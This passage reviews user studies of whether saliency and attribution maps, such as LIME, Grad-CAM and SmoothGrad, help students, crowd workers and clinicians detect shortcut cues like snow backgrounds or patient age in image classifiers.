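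The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

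| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues made the classifier bad on purpose, to test whether people would detect the problem, but people often retell this as an accidental discovery. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for example, says in the instructions for a user study that most training images of wolves "happened to include snowy scenes". Ribeiro and colleagues knew the cue from the start, and their evidence that the classifier relied on it was its behaviour on the 60 other photographs. The experiment therefore shows what people notice on a map but is not a case of a map uncovering an unknown shortcut.

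The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look at the same ten photographs, especially since both errors were consistent with the classifier relying on it. Still, 13 more students named the background after seeing the explanations, and a second look alone seems unlikely to account for all of them.

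Ribeiro and colleagues ran a larger test on text, using misleading cues that were already in the data. They trained two classifiers to sort online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". One learned from the original posts, in which headers and authors' names gave away many of the answers, and the other learned from posts with many of these cues removed. The first classifier did better on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on web pages from other sources (57.3% against 69.0%).

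Groups of 100 Mechanical Turk workers compared explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. They saw up to six highlighted words in each of up to six documents. The groups were good at picking the classifier that generalised better, whichever explanation method they saw, even though the other classifier scored higher on held-out data. Comparing two classifiers made the task easier, because the workers only had to decide which one's words looked less relevant. A similar comparison revealed the copyright tag in the horse photographs.

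### Predicting what the classifier will answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the wolf experiment with comparison groups. They tested whether people understood the classifier well enough to predict its answers, instead of asking whether they trusted it.

The 242 participants on this task each saw one kind of map or none. In each of three sessions, they studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. The classifier was wrong about half of the animals, so someone who simply named the animal would score about 50%. The researchers divided the accuracy of people who had trained with maps by the accuracy of people who had trained without them:

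$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for photograph $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ photographs with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same photographs without maps. The last column of the table summarises this ratio over the three sessions. People averaged 82.5% accuracy with Grad-CAM and 61.6% without maps, a ratio of 1.34.

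| Map shown during training | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1 |
| Conspicuous areas, computed without the classifier | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
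| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

People did significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no map. The map of conspicuous areas did not improve their results, so the benefit of the other three did not come merely from having a coloured overlay.

This is good evidence that maps can help people work out a classifier's rule from a few examples. But the snow or grass filled much of the background in every photograph, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse grid. A small tag in a fifth of the pictures would have been a harder test. The participants also did not have to judge whether the rule was legitimate.

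The maps were less useful for other tasks. When 240 people tried to learn how a classifier told two families of leaves apart, gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped, but Grad-CAM did not help significantly. A third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which a network had misclassified. None of the six methods helped the 241 participants, who averaged 59.9% without maps and 60.0% with the best method.

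Colin and colleagues suggest that the foxes were difficult because a map can highlight, for example, the ears without showing what about them matters. In line with this, the maps helped less when the regions they highlighted looked more alike in the two classes. This evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

The researchers also tested whether more faithful maps were more useful, measuring faithfulness with the deletion score. They found at best a weak relationship, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. A developer therefore cannot assume that the method with the highest faithfulness score is the best one to show people.

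### Participants who were not warned

Adebayo and colleagues, whose 2022 work produced the similarity scores described earlier, also tested whether people would reject a model with a planted shortcut if nobody had told them it might have one. They randomly assigned 200 participants to two groups and told only one about possible misleading cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

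Some ratings came with SmoothGrad maps and some with no explanation. The researchers also tested two alternatives to attribution maps. TCAV scores how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as floppy ears, using the concept activation vectors described earlier. *Influence functions* rank the training images by how much each affected the model's error on the image in question. These were the median ratings:

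| Explanation | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, defective model | Warned, normal model | Warned, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for unwarned participants and that only TCAV was effective for warned ones. The ratings support this if an effective method must lead people to reject the defective model, since only the warned participants given TCAV rated it below 3, the middle of the scale.

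SmoothGrad had some effect by a less demanding standard. In the group without a warning, the median for the defective model was one point lower with SmoothGrad than with no explanation, and the researchers mark the SmoothGrad result as statistically significant. The median for the normal model stayed at 4, so the maps did not simply make people more critical of every model. With influence functions, both models had a median of 3. A developer who becomes doubtful after seeing a map could run an intervention test, even if they aren't ready to reject the model.

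However, a one-point change in a median can make a small difference look large. If five of eleven people choose 3 and six choose 4, the median is 4, but it drops to 3 if one person switches from 4 to 3. The warned participants, like the others, had a median of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation, but their SmoothGrad result was not significant.

It is also uncertain how well the results apply to people who examine models for a living. The researchers describe the participants as practitioners, but only 30 identified themselves as machine learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. Professionals might learn more from the maps, or they might be more confident when they misread them.

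### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

In hospitals, a map usually accompanies a prediction about a particular patient. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model in this situation. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospital medicine in 13 US states.

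Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They assessed two patients without a model, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six with a model's predictions, using standard models for three patients and biased models for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

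| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Changes are relative to the baseline, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. With biased predictions, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The researchers conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm, but the interval is also compatible with heatmaps undoing more than half of the 11.3-point loss. Even with heatmaps, the clinicians did much worse than they had without any model.

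The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that researchers trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. It gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmap for one patient without pneumonia highlighted bones outside the lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought such maps were obvious and expected participants to notice something was wrong.

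To use that heatmap as a warning, a clinician had to realise that the bones revealed the patient's age and that the model was using age instead of signs of pneumonia. Colin and colleagues describe the same problem with the foxes. Some clinicians may also have known why the bones were highlighted and thought it reasonable for a model to consider age.

The biased predictions lowered accuracy mostly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions the patients did not have. The study used an online survey, and its participants were younger than average for their professions. It focused on clinicians who make treatment decisions, and other specialists might understand the heatmaps better.

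### Other recent studies

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it assessed as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% without a model, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The experiment tested whether maps add to the benefit of a helpful model, not whether they protect readers against a defective one.

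*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a study in which 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated 60 maps on whether each gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings do not measure whether people can spot a shortcut.

The 2025 study that retold the wolf story asked participants to remove irrelevant concepts from two image classifiers. For one classifier, participants judged image patches that illustrated each concept, much as someone might examine the regions highlighted by an attribution map. But they first received an explanation of shortcuts and instructions to look for them, so their task resembled that of the warned group in the dog-breed study.

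Another approach is to withhold inaccurate predictions so that clinicians don't have to recognise them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned 259 clinicians to see a model's inaccurate predictions or to have them withheld. Withholding them partly restored the accuracy of treatment decisions, but it also increased false negatives, at least among clinicians who were new to AI. A hospital can only do this if it can tell which predictions to withhold, and a model that relies on a shortcut may be confident when it is wrong.

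### Why the results differ

Adebayo and colleagues favour prior knowledge of the cue as the explanation. They argue that explanation methods have mostly identified cues that people already suspected, and have done less well with unexpected ones. Their study supports this for TCAV, where the defective model's median was 2 with the warning and 3 without it. For SmoothGrad, the median was 3 either way. In the wolf experiment, many people worked out the cue from the pictures, so prior knowledge may matter less when a cue is large, familiar and visible in most images.

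A pattern across several maps is also easier to interpret than a single oddity. Suppose one model in ten relies on a hospital marker, and the marker is highlighted in 90% of those models' maps and 30% of other models' maps. One map with a highlighted marker raises the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 25%. Five such maps in a row raise it to about 96%, if the errors in the maps are independent.

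Looking at more attribution maps from one model may not help people judge it. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, watermarks received attribution even in models for which they carried no information, so more maps from the same model would mostly repeat the false alarm. Maps from a second model would help more. An expert with thousands of maps can inspect clusters of them, an approach that *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes as an early step towards automating such audits.

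The students in the wolf experiment saw ten predictions from one classifier together, and Colin and colleagues' participants studied 15. The clinicians saw only three biased predictions, alongside three standard ones. They also had to diagnose a patient each time, whereas a developer auditing a model can respond to a strange map by collecting more images or editing the suspected cue. A strange map does not mean that the prediction is wrong, since a model can give the right answer for a bad reason.

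Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had made a similar distinction in 2021, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients safer. A heatmap does not show which property of the highlighted area mattered, so clinicians have to guess, and people tend to assume it was the one they would have used themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough testing on internal and external data, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

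They still think explanations can help developers and auditors look for faults in a model or study its behaviour across many cases. The experiments with wolves and with clinicians fit this division, although none gave the same people the same maps for both tasks. Such audits are still needed after thorough testing, because some shortcuts, such as chest tubes, also work at other hospitals.
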